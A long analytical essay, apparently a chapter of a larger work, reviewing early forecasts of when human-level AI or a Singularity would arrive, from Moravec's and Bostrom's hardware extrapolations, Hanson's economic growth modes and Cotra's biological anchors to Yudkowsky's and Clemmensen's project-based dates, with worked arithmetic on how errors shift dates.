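Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to do that, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the estimate based on the retina had been ten times higher, an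 efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess comparison adds little support.

Moravec thought that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would use one to imitate a person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore estimated when a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The computers that individual AI programs ran on in 1998 did about 5 × 10⁸, so reaching 10¹⁴ would take 17.6 doublings. At 18 months each, that takes 26 years, until 2024, which fits Moravec's forecast of the 2020s. He knew that many engineers expected chips to stop improving, but he pointed out that they had expected the same in the mid-1970s and progress had then sped up.

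Bostrom took Moravec's figure as the low end of a range and counted synapses, the connections between neurons, to get the high end. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise, and a program might replace a thousand such neurons with something simpler.

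The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take six doublings, which Bostrom expected between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take sixteen doublings, which he expected between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. But he thought Moore's law had much predictive power for only about fifteen years, until 2012, and the dates for 10¹⁷ assume that the trend continues after that.

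Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, kept the same range for the brain's computing power but used a slower doubling time of two years. He still expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019, because he started from Blue Gene, a machine IBM was planning that would do more than 10¹⁵ in about 2005. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take another 6.6 doublings, which leads to 2018. If he had started from the fastest computer of 2000, which did about 10¹³, he would have arrived at 2027.

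### How errors turn into years

In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, a minority of the participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case computers might be too slow by a factor of ten billion. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, describes a similar split. Optimists thought that hardware a hundred or a thousand times better would be enough, while others believed that much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells and that a machine would need a million times as much power.

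These disagreements move the projected date less than their size suggests. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by about 15 years, because a thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, or ten doublings. The table shows how far other errors move it.

| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Delay if speed doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
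|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 10 billion | 33 years | 50 years | 66 years |

So if the trend lasted, even the more pessimistic minority at the workshop would have had to wait only about fifty years longer than someone who thought the computers of 1992 were already fast enough. But Vinge expected that, if neurons really are that powerful, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress.

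The doubling time matters more when the gap between available and required computing power is wider. Changing it from 12 to 18 months delays the forecast date by three years for Bostrom's low estimate and eight years for his high one. A forecaster who expects to need a great deal of computing power should therefore focus less on estimating the brain's capacity and more on how fast computing power will grow.

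We can also use this arithmetic to convert uncertainty about the brain into a probability of AGI for each year. Suppose someone in 1997 is sure that the brain's computing power is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely, and expects AGI as soon as a supercomputer is fast enough. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, the probability is spread evenly over the fifteen years from about 2007 to 2022, which gives 6.7 percent per year, or about 1 in 5,500 on the first day.

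Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, used a cruder method in 2001. He estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2021, then added thirty years for safety. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the extra thirty years would cover a millionfold error in the hardware estimate.

### Dates based on price

Moravec's $1,000 threshold was a round number. Two people on the mailing lists tried to work out the price at which a computer would compete with a person.

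In *RE: Whats in store for 2008?*, a post to the Extropians list, the pseudonymous nde_plume (2001) accepted Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second but argued that an employer gets very little of that. An engineer works 20 percent of the hours in a week and spends half of that time communicating, and only a tenth of the brain handles conscious thought. nde_plume then halved the figure twice more, because people think about one thing at a time and because brains did not evolve for engineering, which left 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. At a salary of $80,000 a year, an employer gets about 10¹⁴ operations per dollar. A $500 Pentium board running for three years delivered 1.8 × 10¹⁴ per dollar, so by this estimate computers already provided more useful computation for the money than engineers did.

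This result depends entirely on the discounts, which together divide the brain's power by 400. Without them, the engineer delivers about 200 times as many operations per dollar as the Pentium, and computers need almost eight more doublings to catch up, which would take until about 2012. The discount for conscious thought is especially doubtful, because it assumes the other nine-tenths of the brain contribute nothing to an engineer's work. The poster admitted the calculation was very approximate and called any date for the software "a crap shoot".

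Dani Eder's message to SL4 in January 2003, described earlier, left out such discounts. He thought computers were 5 to 20 years away from his break-even prices of $30,000 to $30 per teraflop. Adding seven years for putting the machines to use, he predicted a Singularity between 2015 and 2030. The range is 15 years wide because his estimate of the brain's computing power was uncertain by a factor of a thousand and he evidently expected prices to halve every 18 months. In 1993, according to AI Impacts, he had argued for 2035, based partly on hardware and partly on human population growth.

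Michael LaTorra replied that this kind of analysis was reasonable, but that all three inputs (the brain's computing power, the price of computing and the time needed for deployment) were too uncertain to pin down the date. For example, people might adopt the new machines much faster than they had adopted personal computers.

LaTorra was right that the inputs were uncertain, but they don't all matter equally. The date would move by only five years if the machine were worth $300,000 instead of $3 million, or if deployment took two years instead of seven. Eder's range already allowed for a thousandfold disagreement about the brain, but it left out uncertainty about whether anybody would have a program for the computer to run. LaTorra came closer to addressing this when he suggested watching what computers could design. He pointed to a new article in *Scientific American* about a cluster of 1,000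 Pentium chips running a program that imitates evolution. The method had reinvented 15 patented electronic circuits.

### Adding time for the software

Forecasters differed in how they accounted for the time needed to develop the software. AI Impacts records that David Waltz in 1988 expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought that AI might take another twenty years. Richard Sutton in 2015 gave a one-in-two chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware. Bostrom assumed that hardware and software would progress in parallel, so AGI would arrive when the slower of the two was finished, whereas Waltz added the software time to the hardware date. Bostrom thought that researchers could copy the brain's basic learning methods without understanding everything about it, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would have learned enough by about 2012.

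Bostrom's main evidence was that the brain's outer layer, the cortex, seems to be a flexible, general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area learned to respond to visual features. If the cortex is such a learner, a programmer would need to discover only a few learning rules and a suitable starting structure. This makes the software problem look smaller, but leaves open how long it would take to find those rules.

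*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes people's misunderstanding of the future to their ancestors' expectation that it would be much like the present. Kurzweil arrived at 2029, the date in his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, mostly by extrapolating hardware, and he believed that the understanding needed for the software was growing exponentially too. This assumption removes the extra delay for software, but it is harder to check. Computer speed has a unit, so anyone can see whether it is doubling and how far it has to go, but there is no agreed unit for understanding the brain.

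Moravec had better evidence that AI software improves as hardware does. He wrote that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but those used by AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second because funding fell and more groups shared it. AI barely advanced during that time. After 1990, the computing power available to each AI program doubled every year, and programs could soon read print, transcribe speech and drive vans along roads. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions per second, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared at a hundred million.

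This record makes it more likely that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back, although researchers also had more time to improve their methods. But the record comes mainly from perception, and Moravec admitted that the data "fades" at about 10¹⁰ instructions per second. That is one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain, so he had to extrapolate across most of the range.

Vinge also based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 on hardware trends, but he expected trouble with the software. In 1993 he wrote that the software would probably take many false starts, so AI would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. When he annotated the essay in 2003, he kept his dates but added that people may build fast enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a mind, which he considered the strongest argument against a Singularity. He expressed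 this as a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

If that is true, each doubling of computer speed improves software by the same amount, so software improves linearly while hardware improves exponentially. This alone would only delay AGI, since linear improvement still reaches any given level eventually. To prevent AGI, hardware would have to stop improving first. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that this could happen if software became too weak to support research on radically new hardware. He listed other warning signs, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law.

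By 2005, one of Vinge's rules for programmers was "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated" (Vinge 2005, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*). He instead offered several scenarios, including one in which computing collapses, one in which it levels off and leaves programmers with old software forever, and one in which it keeps growing and leads to the Singularity. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a disaster.

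### Hanson's growth phases

Hanson (1998) tried to date the next great change from economic history, without estimating the brain's computing power. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, he found that estimates of total world production over the last two million years fit well with a few phases of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

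The mathematical problem is how to join two phases. Hanson combined an older economy x and a newer economy y with the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a determines how sharp the change is. If a equals 1, the two simply add up. If a is large, the economy switches quickly to whichever phase is bigger, and if a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. His best fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and workers, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other grow.

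| Phase | Time for the economy to double | Start of its dominance | Doublings it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

The date for industry looks odd because the change is so gradual. In this model, the world economy was still in the middle of that change in 2000, so production was doubling only about every 15 years.

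Each new phase grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the last. If another phase speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double about every two weeks. To estimate when this might start, Hanson assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as an earlier phase. Hunting and farming suggest that the next phase should have started in 1976 or 1996. The growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which he counted as an even earlier phase with 16 doublings, suggests 2072. When he counted only the doublings during the time that each phase dominated, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. A second version of the model, which added four exponentials, gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

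Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 only. The version with four exponentials predicted that production would grow 35-fold in the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it dated the dominance of industry to about 2060 instead of 2020. But it got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years. He concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. An error of forty years makes it hard to tell whether the next phase will begin in 2030 or 2070.

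His other work gave different dates. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a model of the supply and demand for investment and estimated that the change to fast growth was about 150 years away. Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he returned to the growth phases and wrote that the next one was either overdue or due by around 2075.

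Hanson argued separately that AI would cause the next phase, since the production figures don't show this. About two-thirds of income in rich countries pays directly for labour, so an invention that replaces human workers can speed up the whole economy much more than one that only makes mining or manufacturing cheaper. He thought the most likely way to get such an invention within a century was to scan a human brain and simulate it in detail. People could therefore accept his history and still disagree with him about AI, or expect AGI long before the economy speeds up.

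Other people on the Extropians list distrusted this kind of curve-fitting. In February 2000, Anders Sandberg discussed a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted curves to population and economic data and found a singularity in about 2058. Sandberg (2000), in *A (not very convincing) singularity paper*, objected that their equations were bound to produce a singularity somewhere, and that their population data all came from before birth rates slowed. Finney (2000), in *Financial singularity*, noted that Johansen and Sornette's paper was similar in spirit to Hanson's, and that with so many adjustable parameters a good fit "isn't all that hard to achieve".

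Sandberg's objection applies less to Hanson, whose exponentials never reach infinity. Hanson had compared them with a curve that does, but it fitted much worse and reached infinity in 2004. In the best-known curve of that kind, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since 1960. Finney's objection is harder for Hanson to answer, because the human economy has changed phase only twice. Those changes show that growth can speed up enormously, but two cases are little evidence for the timing of a third.

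Faster computers also don't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) argued that the effect depends on how much more computing people buy as the price falls. If a 10 percent fall in price leads people to buy over 10 percent more, spending on computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and growth in that part approaches the pace of Moore's law, about 70 percent a year. If they buy only a little more, the share shrinks and the improvement in computers adds little to overall growth. Hanson similarly observed that personal computers had been doubling in power for their price every couple of years, but that users of word processors barely noticed.

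### When the machines arrived

The hardware forecasts were largely accurate. In an October 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This passed Moravec's estimate for the brain within the period Bostrom had predicted. Summit, an American supercomputer, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, also within his range. The cheap machine Moravec predicted also arrived roughly on time. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that costs about $1,600 and does about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, though only on work that can be split into many parallel parts.

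AGI didn't follow the first of these machines. In the same month as Bostrom's postscript, a Stanford University robot car won a race by driving 132 miles through the desert, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI then or in 2008. In 2018, computers could beat anyone at Go and recognise objects in photographs, but they couldn't do most office jobs. Either Moravec's figure was too low to predict when AGI would arrive, or software was the bottleneck, and we can't tell which from the hardware's arrival alone.

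Bostrom's 2005 postscript also shows how easily the estimated computing requirement can grow. The Blue Brain project had started to simulate a small column of a brain's cortex in great detail. Simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his earlier maximum. If computing power doubled every 18 months from the level of Blue Gene/L, such hardware would arrive in about 2030. Bostrom saw this requirement as a possible upper bound on what intelligence needs, but a forecaster who keeps requiring more detailed simulations can always predict that AGI is a few decades away.

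The early estimates also measured how fast a computer must be to run a mind, which was the wrong quantity for the kind of AI that later succeeded. Modern AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and the total computing used for that training is a much bigger obstacle than the computing needed to run the trained system. Moravec expected big computers to train programs that would then run on smaller ones, but he didn't include the training in his date.

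A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so a brain that does 10¹⁴ operations per second has done about 10²³ in total by then, and one that does 10¹⁷ has done about 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. It wrote fluent text but was far from AGI, so Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ was again too low when applied to training.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the method in a long report that estimated the computing needed to train transformative AI. As Epoch AI explains, she considered six hypotheses, or "biological anchors", about how much that would be. One uses the computing a human brain does by age 32, and another uses all the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Three start from the brain's processing power and differ in how much data they assume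 it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has helped. The sixth starts from the human genome. Cotra weighted the hypotheses by how plausible she found them and asked when somebody could afford each amount of computing.

She also replaced Moore's law with three trends: falling prices for computing, rising spending on it, and algorithms that need less of it for the same result. Multiplying these gives the growth of "effective compute". The report put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten.

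In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) updated her probability of transformative AI to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She did so because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen AI progress surprisingly fast.

Alexander reassessed the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought it had been right that AI would improve mainly through more computing, and close to right about spending and prices. Its big mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, but according to an assessment by John Crox, it grew 10.7-fold. Better algorithms were cutting the computing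 needed for the same result to a third each year, while the model had assumed gains of about 30 percent.

Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from one study of image classification, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 68 percent gain in efficiency per year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, which have more room for improvement, than on easy ones such as image classification.

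The choice of growth rate changes the date by about ten years. Alexander describes the gap in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Starting from 2020, closing it takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year, which gives 2042, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2032. These dates are close to the medians of the full models, which were 2043 in Davidson's version and 2030 when Crox put in the newer growth rates.

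The same growth makes the estimate of the brain's computing power much less important. A thousandfold error in that estimate moved the date by 15 years in 2000, but moves it by less than three at 10.7-fold annual growth. That growth rate depends on rising spending, and companies can't multiply their budgets every year forever. If they stop before AGI arrives, each further tenfold increase in computing power will take longer, and disagreements about the brain will matter again.

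People still argue about whether Cotra's method was sound. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that nobody could get good numbers from quantities they didn't understand, and that a new kind of AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Alexander replied that no such change had come and that the effects of computing had mostly been predictable. Removing every anchor except the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the extreme anchors cancel out.

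*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence with an analogy. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5 percent growth, but also gives some probability to Christ returning and some to generous aliens arriving. These extremes may cancel out, but nobody should trust the middle of the forecast, because the same person produced it. The post argues that the evolution anchor was a similar warning, since more than 90 percent of it comes from tiny worms called nematodes.

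The post also disputes that AI simply followed the trend in training computation. It cites estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about two and a half times as many as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as many as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which Cotra's model didn't measure. One commenter estimated that this provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but thought the approach couldn't go much further because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

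The analogy is a good reason to distrust the averaging, but it doesn't show that extrapolation failed. When Crox changed only the growth rates in Davidson's model, the median moved by 13 years, to a date that many forecasters now find reasonable. That agreement is weak evidence, because 2030 hasn't come yet and Crox knew which way opinion had moved. The record does show that Cotra's model understated the uncertainty. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median, largely because it treated an uncertain growth rate as a single known number.

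Some forecasters have since used the trend in effective compute without relying on a guess about the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute it takes to automate programming by extrapolating from measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can already complete.

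## Software and project plans as grounds for an early date

Forecasters who extrapolate computing power usually expect the software to follow some years after the hardware. Some people on the lists thought that computers were already fast enough, or soon would be, and that AGI only required someone to work out the design and write the program. In that case the date depends on how good the ideas are, how many people work on them and who funds them. The date could be early, and people could bring it forward. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because there is no public trend in good ideas to extrapolate.

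Yudkowsky and Clemmensen both reasoned this way and arrived at dates before 2010. Yudkowsky thought the missing software was a program that could think by itself, while Clemmensen thought it was one that would help people and computers think together.

### The Plan to Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, Yudkowsky called his schedule an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future, not predict it. His predictions were in an appendix, which estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and added that recent news might justify 2010 or earlier.

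The 2010 target follows from these figures. Yudkowsky feared nanotechnological weapons and wanted AI to come first, which meant developing it about ten years sooner than the pace at the time would allow. He thought this was possible because AI is relatively easy to speed up with money, but a deadline is not evidence of how long the work will take.

He thought that producing a mind would take more than a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He expected it to need more original programming than any single project could do, so other people would have to do most of it. He planned to give away a core program called Aicore as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. He expected companies to adopt it because it would help them write and debug ordinary programs, and an industry to grow up around it. He also planned a new programming language called Flare.

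| Stage | What it was | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A cut-down version of the language | 6 to 12 months to release, 1 to 2 years until stable enough for AI work |
| Aicore One | A general framework for programs that reason | 2 to 3 years until it did something impressive, 4 until it had many users |
| Flare One and Two | The full language, then a version with AI built in | None, except at least a year between the two |
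| Aicore Two | A major rewrite using what had been learned | None |
| Self-optimizing compiler | AI that can understand and speed up any program, including itself | After Flare and Aicore had existed for "a few years" |
| Aicore Three | A version that starts to redesign itself | None |
| Elisson | The seed AI | None |

Only the first four years of Yudkowsky's plan have real estimates. He reasoned that a project that started a gold rush in AI within four years ought to manage the remaining stages in six. Six years was the time left before 2010, and it had to cover all the hardest stages, which he thought it pointless to schedule in advance. He also called all his development times "wild guesses" that could stretch indefinitely or, less likely, shrink. At the time, Flare consisted of about half a megabyte of private notes, and Aicore was "simply an idea".

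Yudkowsky's budget started at about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years. This would pay for two full-time developers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore. With about $10 million, the Singularity Institute could hire whole teams and get through most of the stages, given indefinite time. With $100 million to $1 billion, he thought it would definitely reach the Singularity, but said only that it "may even" beat the nanotechnology deadline.

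The plan also required genius. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had once said that success would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky didn't know how much of this was still needed, but he planned as if the ideas he already had were enough. AI's long record of failure didn't discourage him, because he thought only Eurisko had been an attempt at a whole mind, and that it had done "pretty well". If he was right, the failures of other programs were weak evidence about his project's chances, but there was also almost no evidence that projects like his succeed.

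### From 2025 to 2008

Within about a year, Yudkowsky dropped the idea that AI needed an industry. He explained in a note added to the plan that a private team might be able to design a seed AI in three stages, and that the old strategy was now a fallback.

In January 2001, he mentioned on the Extropians list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) asked whether he was counting on a software breakthrough or a new kind of hardware. Fehlinger, a programmer, expected desktop computers in 2008 to have 10-gigahertz processors and gigabytes of memory. He thought all the computers on the planet combined would still be too crude to compare with a brain. His own hopes rested on a breakthrough such as molecular or quantum computing, but he doubted that anyone could manufacture the results by 2008.

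Yudkowsky replied with four reasons. The main one was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race linking its computers together to run a seed AI.

Yudkowsky had also lowered his estimate of the computing needed, by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells work at only about 200 steps per second, and a computer that slow would need a huge number of processors working in parallel just to run a spreadsheet. He concluded that the brain uses most of its parallel power to do in one slow step what a fast processor could do in a series of quick ones.

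That revision could have produced the new date without any design. Yudkowsky recalled the next day that his old estimate had computers matching the brain, at 10¹⁷ operations per second, in 2025. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, cutting the required power to a thousandth moves the date 15 years earlier, to 2010, and cutting it to a ten-thousandth moves it 20 years earlier, to 2005. The new date, 2008, falls between the two.

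Much therefore depended on an argument that Yudkowsky gave in one paragraph. A fast processor saves work only if the brain's parallel activity is mostly a way of coping with slow parts. Some of that activity is clearly necessary however fast the processor is. The retina, for example, has to detect edges at a million points, and a computer that handles them one at a time still has to handle them all. If just 1 percent of the brain's operations are unavoidable, the saving is at most a hundredfold. Yudkowsky did not estimate this share.

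Yudkowsky also wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the Singularity idea had also exceeded his expectations, but by less. Progress in AI and cognitive science is a direct reason to expect AGI sooner. Progress in nanotechnology is a reason only to the extent that it leads to better computers. Otherwise, given Yudkowsky's view of the danger from nanotechnology, it makes early AI more desirable but not more likely.

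Yudkowsky's last reason was that he had changed the question. He used to ask how absurd it was to think he would ever collect a pension, and now he asked when he had to finish something to get it done before the Singularity. A forecaster who gives the Singularity a 10 percent chance by 2008 and a 90 percent chance by 2025 would cautiously answer 2008 to the new question and 2025 or later to the old one, so the date can move by 17 years without any change of opinion. Yudkowsky's opinion had changed too, since he now found 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. But his range still extended to 2020, and nobody could tell how much of the move came from the new question.

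### "Where is the beef?"

Samantha Atkins, an engineer on the list, was unimpressed and asked where Yudkowsky had written up his design and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were. She also wanted evidence for his theory about the brain, and preferably peer review of it.

Twenty minutes later, Chris Hibbert defended Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had been answering a question about why he had changed his estimate, not trying to convince anyone, and that his reasons might be tentative or rest on private information. Hibbert found some of them "speculative and optimistic at best", but he had trouble arguing with the last one, that someone who believes it is crucial to win a race should plan around an early estimate of when it will end.

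Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. He had not claimed to have written it down, raised the money or hired anyone. The institute would first get tax-exempt status, then he would make the design detailed enough for engineers to start work, and then the institute would find the money and engineers. As for peer review, he felt responsible only for making his best guess from the best argument he had.

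Atkins replied that he was betting his whole strategy on such arguments. Because the stakes were so high, he needed as many competent people as possible to check them for mistakes. Planning the development early would also show how much money and how many engineers to look for. She offered to help.

Hibbert was right that a person can honestly report a belief without being able to prove it. But Atkins had the better argument about how much weight others should give the date. An inventor also finds out what is missing from a design by writing it down in detail, and Yudkowsky had not yet done this when he moved the date by 17 years.

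A year later, Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, asked Yudkowsky whether his estimate had changed again. Yudkowsky answered that it was now 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real guess and that he had widened it until dates outside the range seemed unlikely. Three months before, he had described a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010, so his expected date may have moved slightly later, although a peak is not the same as a likely range.

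### Clemmensen's shortcut

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, agreed with the sceptics that AI research had major gaps to fill. He wanted to get around them by letting people do whatever computers couldn't. People would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate and present the results as a moving picture, much as a flight simulator does. The user would steer with a joystick and a microphone. Clemmensen thought existing hardware was probably good enough and that "the software is the hard part".

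He expected such a team to become slightly better at inventing technology than the most intelligent human. It would then rewrite its own software and, within hours, make the best possible use of every computer on the internet. Within three weeks, it would buy control of companies and have them build the machines it needed.

The advantage of this route over Yudkowsky's is that it needs no breakthrough in understanding the mind and every improvement is useful immediately. Clemmensen considered better tools for programmers the most cost-effective way to bring the date forward. Yudkowsky took the self-optimizing compiler in his plan from Clemmensen.

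The weak point is the assumption that better tools lead to runaway progress. In July 1998, Clemmensen argued that programmers were still so unproductive that a breakthrough was "not unreasonable". Bryan Moss had objected that programmers might need something like AI just to keep software growing at its current rate. They disagree about whether productivity grows faster than difficulty, as it must for progress to run away. If each generation of tools doubles programmers' productivity but the next generation takes twice as much work, every generation takes equally long. If it takes three times as much work, each generation takes 50% longer than the one before. Clemmensen's paper has no figures for productivity or difficulty.

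It has no date either. The year 2006 comes from his separate ten-year prediction. When Clemmensen called it arbitrary in January 2002, Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, pretended to be shocked that an "esteemed extropian" could do such a thing. Clemmensen still believed he was correct, and argued that exponential change doesn't become obvious to most people until late. This is true, since something that doubles every year is at only 3 percent of its final level five years before the end. A lack of visible signs in 2002 was therefore compatible with a Singularity in 2006, but equally compatible with one in 2016 or none at all.

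### What a private insight can support

A talented person's certainty of having found the answer is weaker evidence the more often people feel equally certain about designs that don't work. Suppose that a working design would convince its inventor 90 percent of the time and a faulty one 10 percent of the time. The inventor's confidence then multiplies the odds that the design works by nine. That raises a 10 percent chance to 50 percent, but a chance of about 1 in 1,000 stays below 1 percent. The same calculation applies to the inventor, who can't feel the difference between a correct design and a convincing mistake. Running code would be much stronger evidence, because faulty designs seldom produce programs that work.

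Yudkowsky's change of mind was another reason for caution. In early 2000 he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, and a year later he thought he could build one on a cluster of ordinary computers. His estimate of the difficulty fell this far before anyone had started programming, so it could also rise again.

Yudkowsky continued to expect insight to matter more than computing power. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that a small team with a few deep new insights might build AI in a basement, according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, so the basic design of a brain can't be very large. This is a good argument that the design is small, but even a small design can take a long time to find, just as someone guessing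 a ten-digit code could have to try ten billion combinations.

The AI that later succeeded needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky had in mind. A cluster of 1,000 ordinary computers in 2001 could do about 10¹² operations per second, so training GPT-3 would have taken it 3,000 years. A more efficient design may exist, but nobody has built an AGI on so little hardware.

### From a plan to a forecast

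Plans like Yudkowsky's tend to run late even if every estimate in them is reasonable. If a project has six consecutive stages, each with a 50 percent chance of taking one year, 30 percent of taking two and 20 percent of taking four, a planner who adds up the most likely times expects to finish in six years. But the average stage takes 1.9 years, so the average total is 11.4 years, and the chance of finishing in six is only 1 in 64. Delays add up because a stage can overrun by several years but can't finish several years early. Yudkowsky recognised this imbalance when he wrote that his times were more likely to grow than to shrink, but he did not change his target.

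Plans also leave out work that nobody has thought of yet. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky's later criticism of his early plans was mainly about how difficult and important it is to make AI safe. The schedule in *The Plan to Singularity* has no stage for solving this problem.

Money adds another condition. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he had a "target date" and did not "project" when the Singularity would occur. He would have liked it to come in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving this if somebody gave him $100 million a year. To turn this into a forecast, one has to include the chance of getting the money:

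P(by 2005) = P(funded) × P(by 2005 if funded) + P(not funded) × P(by 2005 if not funded).

Suppose "reasonable" means 40 percent, the chance of getting the money is 2 percent, and the chance of success without it is 1 percent. The overall chance is then 0.8 percent + 0.98 percent, or just under 2 percent. Someone who hears only about the "reasonable chance" will overestimate the probability by a factor of more than twenty.

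People easily lose track of such conditions. Smigrodzki had written about the Singularity coming "as predicted in 2006" and thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's, but it was Clemmensen's arbitrary date. The Singularity Institute also said that its best guess of 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depended heavily on funding, but Garfinkel quotes the dates without that warning.

But Yudkowsky can't excuse all his early forecasts this way. When he described his curve in October 2001, he assumed only that there would be no nuclear war and that the institute would exist. Both conditions held, and 2020 passed without a Singularity. He had apparently given that outcome a probability of about 5 percent.

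### The disavowal and the dispute about it

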